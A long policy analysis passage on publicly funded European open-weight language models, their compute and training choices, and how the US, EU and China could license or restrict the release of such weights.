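JUPITER could do all the computing covered by EuroLLM's grant in about three and a half days, so the project will reach the limit of its grant long before the limits of the machine. The grant provides nearly five times the compute used to train EuroLLM-22B but well under half of what Apertus took, and the team must also use it to add speech, images and video.

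OpenEuroLLM has more computing time, with over 10 million chip-hours on four machines. If every hour were on an A100 running at the best speed BLOOM's engineers reached, the total would be about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On JUPITER's chips it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the higher figure is about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-5, and OpenEuroLLM has to divide its computing time among many models, some of them experiments. OpenEuroLLM (2026) describes a series of two-billion-parameter models, each trained on four trillion tokens, to find the best mix of languages. Each model takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, almost a tenth of Prelude's total.

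Governments could give one project more of the machines they already have, which would bring it much closer to frontier computing budgets without buying more chips, but other scientists would object. Switzerland has had a milder version of this dispute. Apertus uses a significant share of the country's public computing for AI, and its community lead acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about the allocation.

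### The same capability for less compute

Because training methods improve, a public project can match an old frontier model's ability with less compute than that model used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) discusses estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to six each year. The earlier formula for falling costs, t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r), also works for compute, where C is the compute a capability first took, B is the compute a project has and r is the yearly factor.

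If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls by a factor of r each year, it will drop from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the larger EUROPA's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.4 years if r is 3, and in 1.5 years if r is 6. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that would happen in 2027, when EUROPA is due. But EUROPA will more likely use about a tenth of that compute, which would take 2.8 to 4.5 years to match Grok 4, or until 2028 at the earliest.

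Octave Klaba of OVHcloud gives a slightly slower rate. In a company statement quoted by Alliancy, he said the cost of training had fallen 20-fold in three years, which is about 2.7-fold a year. He was launching a product at the time, and his figure is for money, so it also includes any fall in the price of computing.

The choice of starting model affects the answer at least as much as the rate of progress does. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index (150.0 against 147.4) with an estimated eighth of the compute. If GPT-5 is the starting model, the larger EUROPA needs only four to seven months of progress to match it, and the smaller one needs 1.6 to 2.7 years. At the optimistic end of that range, even the smaller EUROPA could match GPT-5 when EUROPA comes out in mid-2027, about two years after GPT-5's release.

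Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fits the calculation even less well. It scored 148.2 in January 2026, about the same as Grok 4, with roughly an 86th of the compute. At the rates above, that reduction should have taken two and a half to four years, but it took less than seven months. The compute figure for Grok 4 may be far too high, or xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Moonshot may also have learned from other companies' models. Whatever the reason, a capable team matched the frontier quality of mid-2025 with slightly less compute than the Swiss used for Apertus.

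Epoch AI found a similar pattern in August 2025. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier. Public projects can now afford to train models of that size.

### Data, people and post-training

Compute does not seem to be the main obstacle for public models, since two of them used far less than Apertus-70B and outperformed it in tests. EuroLLM-22B used about a twelfth of the compute and beat Apertus on eight of ten English tests. The German model Soofi S used about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, a thirteenth of Apertus's total. According to The Decoder, it outperformed Apertus on its consortium's tests of German, English and programming. Ellamind, a member of the consortium, confirmed Soofi S's results with private questions that the model could not have seen in training.

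Much of the difference between EuroLLM and Apertus seems to come from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Before that stage, Apertus-70B was ahead of EuroLLM. EuroLLM's developers then trained their model on about 10.6 million examples, many with answers from stronger open models. Apertus's developers excluded post-training data with overly restrictive licences.

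Neither team used the methods behind the best recent models. The Apertus team did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give this as a reason for Apertus's weak performance in mathematics and programming. EuroLLM's developers had examples of a model working through problems step by step, but they removed the steps and kept only the answers, so EuroLLM-22B never learned to reason at length.

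Data is a more lasting limit. Apertus's developers excluded every website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies made years before the owner opted out. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who chose Apertus as the basis for a version of SEA-LION, told Ibrahim that being truly open-source rules out some data and that performance suffers. A company that keeps its training data secret can use text that an open project would have to justify using to the text's owners.

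Full openness does not have to reduce performance that much, though. Olmo 3.1 32B is also fully open, and in EuroLLM's tests it beat every other model on HumanEval, including those from Google and Alibaba. Its developer trained an earlier model of the same size on 1,024 chips in 56 days, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. Those chips are similar to JUPITER's, and EuroLLM's new grant provides more chip-hours than that. Olmo is much weaker in Europe's smaller languages, but a European consortium with the right engineers could probably match it in English with the computing time it already has.

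Finding those engineers may be harder. *Apertus* lists a core team of 17 people, with several dozen contributors and advisers. They had to invent or adapt much of their training method and track down one fault in Nvidia's chip driver and another in the Linux operating system. OpenEuroLLM has more people, spread across 20 organisations, but it also has to build more models.

Some of the gap is deliberate. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The results so far are therefore weaker evidence of what a government could achieve if it set out to build a frontier model, as the EU has now done with EUROPA. If EUROPA uses good data and gets reinforcement learning right, it could close much of the two-year gap at once. A project with Domyn's experience and about nine days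 of computing time on EuroHPC's network might manage this, but no publicly funded team has yet done anything similar.

### What others can reuse

A fully open release helps other developers even when the model is weak. Apertus's developers published their data-preparation scripts, training code, tests and unfinished versions of the weights. They report that their changes to the model's design and training method made it 30 to 40% more efficient in small-scale trials. Anyone can copy those changes.

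The Apertus team explains how it kept thousands of GH200 chips running together. Early runs slowed down unpredictably until the engineers moved the training data to faster storage, switched off a faulty driver feature and patched Linux. JUPITER uses the same type of chip, so a team training there can avoid weeks of the same trouble. The OSAI Index (2025), which rates how open AI models are, links to the Apertus team's dataset of websites that block AI crawlers. Other developers can use it to respect those sites' refusals.

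Prelude's unfinished versions save researchers compute. Its developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, over the last two trillion tokens of training. As IlSoftware.it points out, researchers can start from a version saved before that phase and try different ways of finishing. By the usual formula, training on two trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of a full run.

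The public projects also depend heavily on freely released data and software, which they could use without asking permission. Prelude's training data includes Olmo's published mix and text from HPLT, and both EuroLLM and Apertus adapted Nvidia's free training software. EuroLLM also published the filter it used to grade web pages for educational quality.

Apertus has had more than four million downloads, though downloads are a poor measure of real use. Its community lead knows of at least 70 organisations or services that use it and over a hundred modified versions. The canton of Ticino translates official documents with it, the Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, and researchers in Lausanne built medical models on it.

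Published methods could spread further than the models. Someone who wants to build a dangerous model would gain little from Apertus's weights, since far stronger ones are free, but could save money by using its training methods and engineering fixes. Requiring a licence to release weights would not stop these methods from being published. Most of them, though, concern the early stages of training, where the leading open-weight companies already have their own methods. The public projects have published much less about how to make a model carry out long tasks on its own, the area where they are furthest behind.

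## What a licensing government can do about a model trained abroad

Suppose the United States refused to license any open model that could break into well-defended networks, but EUROPA turned out to have that ability and the EU let Domyn publish the weights anyway. American officials could try to obstruct the training run, or limit what Americans did with the model after its release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but only at the right chokepoints.

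Few other governments could do as much as the United States, because American companies design the chips in Europe's supercomputers and run the website where most people look for models. If Chile required licenses for AI development, it could restrict its own residents and complain to the European Union, but it could not withhold chips.

### Export law and published weights

US export law generally doesn't restrict published information. A physicist doesn't need a licence to post a paper online, even though people in embargoed countries can read it. The one US rule that dealt specifically with model weights kept this exception.

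The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wanted companies to store such weights abroad only under strict security. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control (ECCN 4E091) excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would have reason to steal them. A strong open model from Europe could therefore have exempted some American closed models from the control.

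The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced on chips made with American technology. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, officials would have refused licences by default outside a short list of allied countries. So a European consortium with a large enough closed model could have needed an American licence to send the weights privately to a partner in Brazil, but not to publish them. The government exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. Just Security connects the exemption to the backlash against SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

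In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced, only in a press release, that it would not enforce the rule, and the text stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. A new chip rule removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

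The United States no longer has a general export control on model weights. The old control would not have covered EUROPA anyway, because EUROPA will be open and will probably be trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Chips

Europe's dependence on American hardware gives the US government more leverage. JUPITER and Leonardo use Nvidia chips, and LUMI uses AMD's. National Law Review argues that every credible national AI programme outside the United States and China still relies on Nvidia hardware and mostly on American partners.

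In its November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department claims broad authority over chips it has already let out of the country. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in third countries. A data centre anywhere in the world needs American authorisation to give companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. It also binds operators who had no part in importing the hardware, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

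The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For each chip, this is the top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip like JUPITER's does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is about

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number for Nvidia's H100. In theory, JUPITER's German operator would need American permission to let Chinese companies use more than about 3% of the machine.

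This doesn't affect a project run by European companies and universities. But a licensing government could write a similar rule for a different use, such as training a large open model without agreed safety tests. It could do so quickly, since the department put the November rule into force without first asking for comments, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

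A rule about what a German laboratory may help to publish might not survive in court. WilmerHale questions whether Congress gave the department the power to impose all of the November rule, which departs from the department's earlier advice on cloud computing. A rule about publishing would need an even broader reading of the same law.

A condition on a chip licence would be easier to defend and has a precedent. National Law Review reports that the department relaxed its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China in January 2026, but required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The US government could ask EuroHPC to promise not to publish any model that failed agreed tests, but it would first have to require licences for chips sold to Europe. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which advanced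 chips already required a licence, and the November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but neither group includes the countries that host EuroHPC's largest machines.

For EUROPA, such a condition would come too late because the chips are already in Europe. The United States could ban repairs and spare parts, but that would work slowly. BLOOM's engineers saw one or two of their 384 chips fail in an average week. If JUPITER's 24,000 chips failed at the same rate and nobody could repair or replace them, the machine would lose about 60 to 125 a week, or 14% to 27% of its chips in a year. That would still leave far more chips than EUROPA needs.

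The damage would fall mostly on other people. Climate scientists and medical researchers use the same computers, and Nvidia and AMD would lose customers. Europe could also retaliate, since the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### People

A government has clearer authority over its own citizens. Since October 2022, Americans, including those living in China, have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Congress or the Commerce Department could try to apply a similar rule to anyone who helps train an unlicensed open model abroad. Such a rule would affect people like the Carnegie Mellon researchers who contributed to EuroLLM-22B.

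Such a rule would deprive a consortium of some skilled people but probably wouldn't stop it. Akiki and colleagues thought that far fewer people could have trained BLOOM, and the current European projects have their own paid staff. An order to a company would do more damage. AMD owns Silo AI, which co-leads OpenEuroLLM, so the US government could try to make AMD withdraw Silo AI from the project. The Finnish engineers could then resign and join one of the project's universities.

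Americans could also keep publishing research that the consortium was free to use, unless the government restricted scientific papers as well. The United States would lose a source of information, since an American engineer on the project might notice a dangerous capability months before officials in Washington could test the model.

### Hosting the weights

Hugging Face would be the obvious place to publish EUROPA, and the American government could order the company to refuse. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia needs Commerce Department licences to sell many of its chips abroad, so under its ownership an informal request might be enough to make Hugging Face refuse.

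*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Removing EUROPA from Hugging Face would stop casual users and disrupt software that downloads models from the site automatically, but it would do little to stop anyone determined to get the weights. Domyn could post them on its own website, someone else could upload them to a Chinese site, and users could share them directly. At two bytes for each of its 400 billion parameters, EUROPA would take up 800 gigabytes. Downloading it over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 18 hours, and downloading Prelude would take 24 minutes.

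A ban would also have to cover altered copies. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises difficult cases for a ban on Chinese models, such as an American company running one on its own servers, a US start-up improving one, or someone in Europe hosting a version derived from one.

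A host can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file, but even brief further training changes the file. Hugging Face would therefore have to decide how much of EUROPA remained in each modified version. If it defined EUROPA broadly, it would remove many harmless models built on it, such as translation tools, but a narrow definition would let people evade the ban with trivial changes.

### Use at home

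After the model is released, the licensing government has the most control over law-abiding organisations in its own country. It can keep the model out of government offices, forbid cloud companies to run it for customers, or ban businesses from using it.

A licensing government can bar a foreign model from its own computers, since it decides what runs on them, and doing so places no burden on other users. According to Sharma, the annual US defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from its systems within 30 days.

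Whether a wider ban would help depends on the danger. Keeping a model out of hospitals prevents much of the harm from its bad medical advice. But a ban would not stop attackers from using a model that is good at hacking, as Amodei argued about Chinese models. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom Tech Policy Press quotes, says an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". The Tech Policy Press article still recommends banning models that fail a mandatory safety review, because the review would otherwise be unenforceable. It acknowledges that someone must first find a way to restrict access to dangerous open models.

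Peng's objection is somewhat weaker for a very large model. EUROPA's weights would fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, so many attackers would have to rent hardware, and American cloud companies could refuse to run the model for them. But storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the weights to 200 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The weights would then fit on three of these chips, which an attacker could rent abroad. A ban on cloud use would therefore make attacks less convenient but would not prevent them.

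A ban would hurt law-abiding users. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. If EUROPA were good and free, a ban would deny it to these founders while their foreign competitors could still use it. Brookings argues that bans on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices.

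A technology also gets harder to remove once people depend on it. Sharma gives the example of Chinese telecoms equipment in rural American networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace it, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. Switching to another AI model is much easier than replacing radio masts, at least while users have built few tools around the first one, so a government that means to ban a model should do it early.

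### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a ban on hosting or downloading weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

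In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Model weights are less clearly covered, because a training program produces them, nobody can read them as text, and most people who download them only want to run the model. But researchers also study weights to learn how models work. OpenEuroLLM's release of Prelude with its data, code and records looks more like scientific communication than a release of weights alone would.

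A foreign developer working abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Hugging Face and its American users can. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. If weights are speech, Americans could argue that they have a similar right to receive EUROPA.

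The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions bars the president from using it to block imports of "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception when he stopped the Trump administration from banning new downloads of TikTok. No court has settled whether the exception covers model weights. Sharma thinks an outright ban on downloads may be unlawful, and she says this is why every limit Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing.

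The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed officials to review material before publication, but only with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Anthropic's draft bill would similarly require the Commerce Department to prove its case to a judge. Licensing with such safeguards could work for an American developer if the law made the developer wait for the ruling. Domyn would not have to wait, so Americans could download EUROPA before the court ruled.

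### What happened with Chinese models

No government has yet tried to keep out an ally's public model because of what it can do. The closest evidence is how the US government treated Chinese open models in 2026, but that case involved a rival country and an accusation of theft.

In July, officials threatened to sanction Moonshot and put it on the Entity List over its alleged use of Anthropic's model. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings as other options. It also reports that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List the year before, and that this would effectively have cut off American access to their technology.

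That probably overstates the effect of a listing, because a listing restricts exports, and someone who downloads a model sends the laboratory very little. Listing would make American companies nervous about working with the laboratory, but it wouldn't make existing copies of its models illegal, and it wouldn't necessarily affect models that others had built from them. Lawfare reports that two days after the June controls on Anthropic's models, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Listing Alibaba would not have taken that model offline.

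Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. He opposed an outright ban because Chinese models were cheap and useful for cyber defence, and could run on a company's own hardware. He also relayed a claim by one of Axios' sources that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. But OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell closed models, soon joined the industry letter against "premature restrictions", according to ComplexDiscovery.

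By mid-October the government had listed no one over the alleged copying, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November officials were discussing a much milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan's supporters hoped to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Meanwhile, the secret framework for testing American frontier models still exempted open ones.

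European governments have been selective as well. The Italian and Czech restrictions on DeepSeek don't cover local copies. They mainly concern where users' data might go, which isn't a problem with a downloaded model.

All this suggests that a government would find it hard to ban a popular open model, even one from a rival. The evidence is weaker for a government that had already adopted licensing, because the Trump administration generally opposes AI regulation and the Chinese models of 2026 were behind the best American ones. A government that had just refused to let an American company release an equally dangerous model would have a much stronger reason to act against the foreign one, if only because the company would demand it.

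### Pressure on an ally

The American government would find it harder to restrict an ally's public model than one from Moonshot. Nobody has accused Domyn of stealing an American model, and officials couldn't claim that EUROPA would make American companies dependent on an adversary. The Commerce Department's power to block foreign information technology covers only countries it has named as foreign adversaries, and none of them is an EU member. Officials would have to base their case on the model's capabilities alone, with test results that European experts could check.

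Washington can persuade another government when it has something that government wants. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure, according to Sharma. Under the November chip rule, the Commerce Department could also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, The Vanguard USA reports.

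The EU has a much larger economy than Malaysia and more ways to retaliate. Its leaders already distrust American control over AI, and a threat to cut off chips over EUROPA would give them more reason to. According to National Law Review, President Macron warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in June 2026 that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. He said a shutoff would hurt the American companies as well as the economies building on their models.

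The United States might get further by asking the EU for help, because the EU has legal powers over the model that no American agency has. The Commission could ask Domyn to delay the release, and if EUROPA posed a systemic risk, it could restrict the model under the AI Act. In return, the United States could give European security teams early access to the strongest American models, so that they could fix flaws during the delay. This exchange would do far less damage than a fight over chips.

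American officials would have to make the request before the weights were public, so they would need evidence early. If Domyn uploaded unfinished versions, as OpenEuroLLM did with Prelude, American testers could examine them without anyone's permission and send Brussels the results, but attackers could download them too. If Domyn kept them private, the Americans would need European cooperation even to find out whether EUROPA was dangerous.

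## Whether restrictions lead more states to fund open models, and whether states will restrict together

A government that restricts AI models might increase the supply of models it can't restrict. Other governments, seeing that they could lose access to American systems, might pay for their own and publish the weights. Each new restriction would then make licensing less effective.

### What came first

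The main European projects began before the controls that are said to have prompted them. OpenEuroLLM started work in February 2025 and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge opened in February 2026, both before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. BLOOM came out before senators began discussing licences.

That competition had required open weights from the start, although EUROPA won it only in June and CNA reported the win alongside European worries about the American controls.

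The claim could still hold for earlier American policy. In an interview with the Financial Times, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, compared the June controls to the previous US administration's limits on chip exports. According to Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială devine o armă geopolitică*, a Romanian summary of the interview, she also said that Brussels had always feared depending on other countries for such technology. If so, the June controls strengthened an existing policy more than they created a new one.

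### What officials said after June

The Commission reacted within two days, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported on 14 June. The next day, Virkkunen said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and called for quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that nobody should hold the "kill switch" to Europe's critical infrastructure.

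A senior official cited the controls as a reason to build European AI, but she was promoting a package of measures on technological sovereignty that the Commission had already presented before the German interview, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *EU-Kommissarin kritisiert US-KI-Exportbeschränkungen* (2026). A package of that size takes months to write. The measures include incentives for building data centres and a new mechanism, run with the European Investment Bank, for investing in European technology companies. Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence is Becoming a Geopolitical Weapon* names Scaleway, OVHcloud and Mistral among the suppliers the EU wants to use.

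Little of this requires publishing weights. A government that fears another country could cut off its access to AI needs a model it controls, and a closed European model would be enough. Multinational projects have an extra reason to publish weights, because no partner could then cut off another, but giving each partner a private copy would provide the same assurance.

European leaders also responded by asking for access. At the G7 summit in June, the leaders of the EU, France, Germany and Italy discussed with Trump a "trusted partners" mechanism that would guarantee them access to the best American models, and Brussels was separately negotiating with Washington for the same guarantee. If those talks succeed, the controls will have led to a deal instead of a rival model.

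Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held five days after the controls began, expects countries to seek assured access to foreign models while also developing something at home in case they lose that access. The memo reports that foreign reactions focused on America's "kill switch" rather than on what the models could do, and that this strengthened the case for national AI. It also finds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, so they may not produce better models even if the case for them is stronger.

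Using a Chinese open model is cheaper than either approach. Lawfare argues that these models are the most available alternative for governments that no longer trust American supply. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Their low prices would explain much of that rise, and it started well before June 2026.

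A government that loses access can therefore negotiate, download a Chinese model, back a closed domestic company or fund an open project. Only the last confirms the claim that restrictions lead more states to fund open models. The best evidence would be a call for proposals, opened after June 2026, that cites the controls as its reason and requires open weights. Virkkunen's statements don't meet that standard. OVHcloud's reason for training Olala from scratch, that companies might stop publishing their models, isn't about the controls either.

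Other governments' reactions probably also depend on how a restriction is designed. The Commission objected to discrimination against partners, and the June controls did single out foreigners, at least on paper. Governments would have less to fear from a licence that made a developer wait for safety tests and then let it sell the model to everyone than from one that permanently forbade publishing the weights, because such a ban would let them use the model only for as long as an American company allowed it.

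### China drafts a licence

The supply of open models from private companies became less certain in the second half of 2026, mostly because of events in China. In early July, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, to discuss limiting foreign access to their best systems. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the controls under discussion as mirroring US controls on Anthropic.

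Later that month, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source at a conference in Shanghai. In the same speech he asked for "security and controllability" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster concluded in August that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance the two. He doubted that officials feared dissidents using open models, because they already watch the domestic internet closely. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests was a more likely reason for a crackdown.

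On 16 October the government published a draft that fits his guess. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 items that would need a licence. The banned items would include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The weights of leading general models would need a licence, so it is misleading to call that part of the draft an "export ban".

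By ChinaTalk's account, a model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October. The largest had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of it. But four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The two tests differ so much because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, favour designs that use only a few of their parameters at a time. The name of one of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion in use for each token. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the compute would be

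C = 6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is far below the first threshold, although the model easily exceeds the second. A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, but the top-ten test might still apply. EUROPA, at a little over 400 billion parameters, would be about a fifth of the size at which the parameter test applies.

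The draft has large exceptions. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it exempts technology that is already public and doesn't restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps or websites. Open-source AI exports would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licensing. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* explains that developers would still legally need a licence, but officials are supposed to grant it quickly. It argues that Beijing gains a veto while promising not to use it. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the outflow rather than stopping it now.

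If the draft becomes law in this form, China will have a general rule requiring permission to send the strongest weights abroad, which neither the United States nor the EU has. This counts against the critics of licensing, who doubted that China would ever follow such rules. It also suggests that restrictions can spread. The compute threshold is the same as in Biden's 2023 order and California's law, and the Commerce Ministry's published answers say it referred to international practice in choosing it.

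Safety may not be the main motive, however. The Commerce Ministry cites the risk of attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. But the draft also covers solar and biomedical technology. It includes chip designs and very large computing clusters too, which The Indian Express says carry no misuse risk. A country that licenses exports to keep an economic advantage could still approve a dangerous model if exporting it brought influence.

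### What the companies did

Some Chinese developers became more careful before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

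The draft may have encouraged Alibaba to withhold the weights, but the company had kept its flagship models closed before. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, reports that they were closed from late 2025 until July 2026, when Alibaba promised open weights for Qwen3.8-Max days after Xi's speech. Alibaba changed course twice in a year and could do so again. It still publishes smaller models, including one in early December. The draft even gives companies a reason to publish sooner, because anything they publish before it takes effect will be exempt.

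DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December, is more systematic. Under it, the company assesses each model separately for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The table follows the descriptions in Inc. Russia and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
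|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | The usual checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee; perhaps a staged release |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the model stays safely below DeepSeek's red lines |

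DeepSeek will test candidates for open release without the protections of its online service, because those protections don't come with downloaded weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for the website or for paid access doesn't extend to the weights. If a model fails at L3, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it with another version or limit some of its abilities. The policy doesn't rule out open release for any particular model.

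This resembles the tiered release that Özcan and colleagues proposed, and it improves on the EU's prize because DeepSeek decides on openness after seeing the model. But it is only a company's promise, which DeepSeek can rewrite. The levels also depend on what other developers have done. If a public project published a model that was excellent at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could release it after the usual checks. A careless release by a public project could therefore loosen a private developer's standards in addition to making a dangerous model available.

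### Projects that lose their supplier

Many governments rely on such companies for model weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 projects to develop language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 depend at least partly on open weights released by others, including four that also train models from scratch. The other 17 only train from scratch.

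Some publicly funded models in wealthy countries are built on Chinese open models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's national AI programme helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Another model from the same programme uses Alibaba's Qwen.

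CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what the Chinese draft means for countries that want AI of their own. The simplest outcome is that the draft stalls their projects, because training a large model from scratch takes, by the earlier estimate, about fifty times as much compute as adapting one. If ten governments each had only enough computing time to adapt a model, their pooled time would cover just a fifth of what training one from scratch requires.

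Losing a supplier could also push governments to train their own models. Those that can't afford it alone would have a good reason to join a multinational project, as European countries have done. There would probably be fewer public models, but more of them would be ones that no foreign company or licensing authority could cut off. Developing these models would take years, while the shortage would begin as soon as an expected release didn't arrive.

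Projects could look for another supplier in the meantime. In July the American company Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Ferrari calls it the strongest open-weight model from a Western laboratory, though still behind the best Chinese ones. The company has disclosed that Inkling's training drew partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a Chinese retreat from open releases might slow Western open models too.

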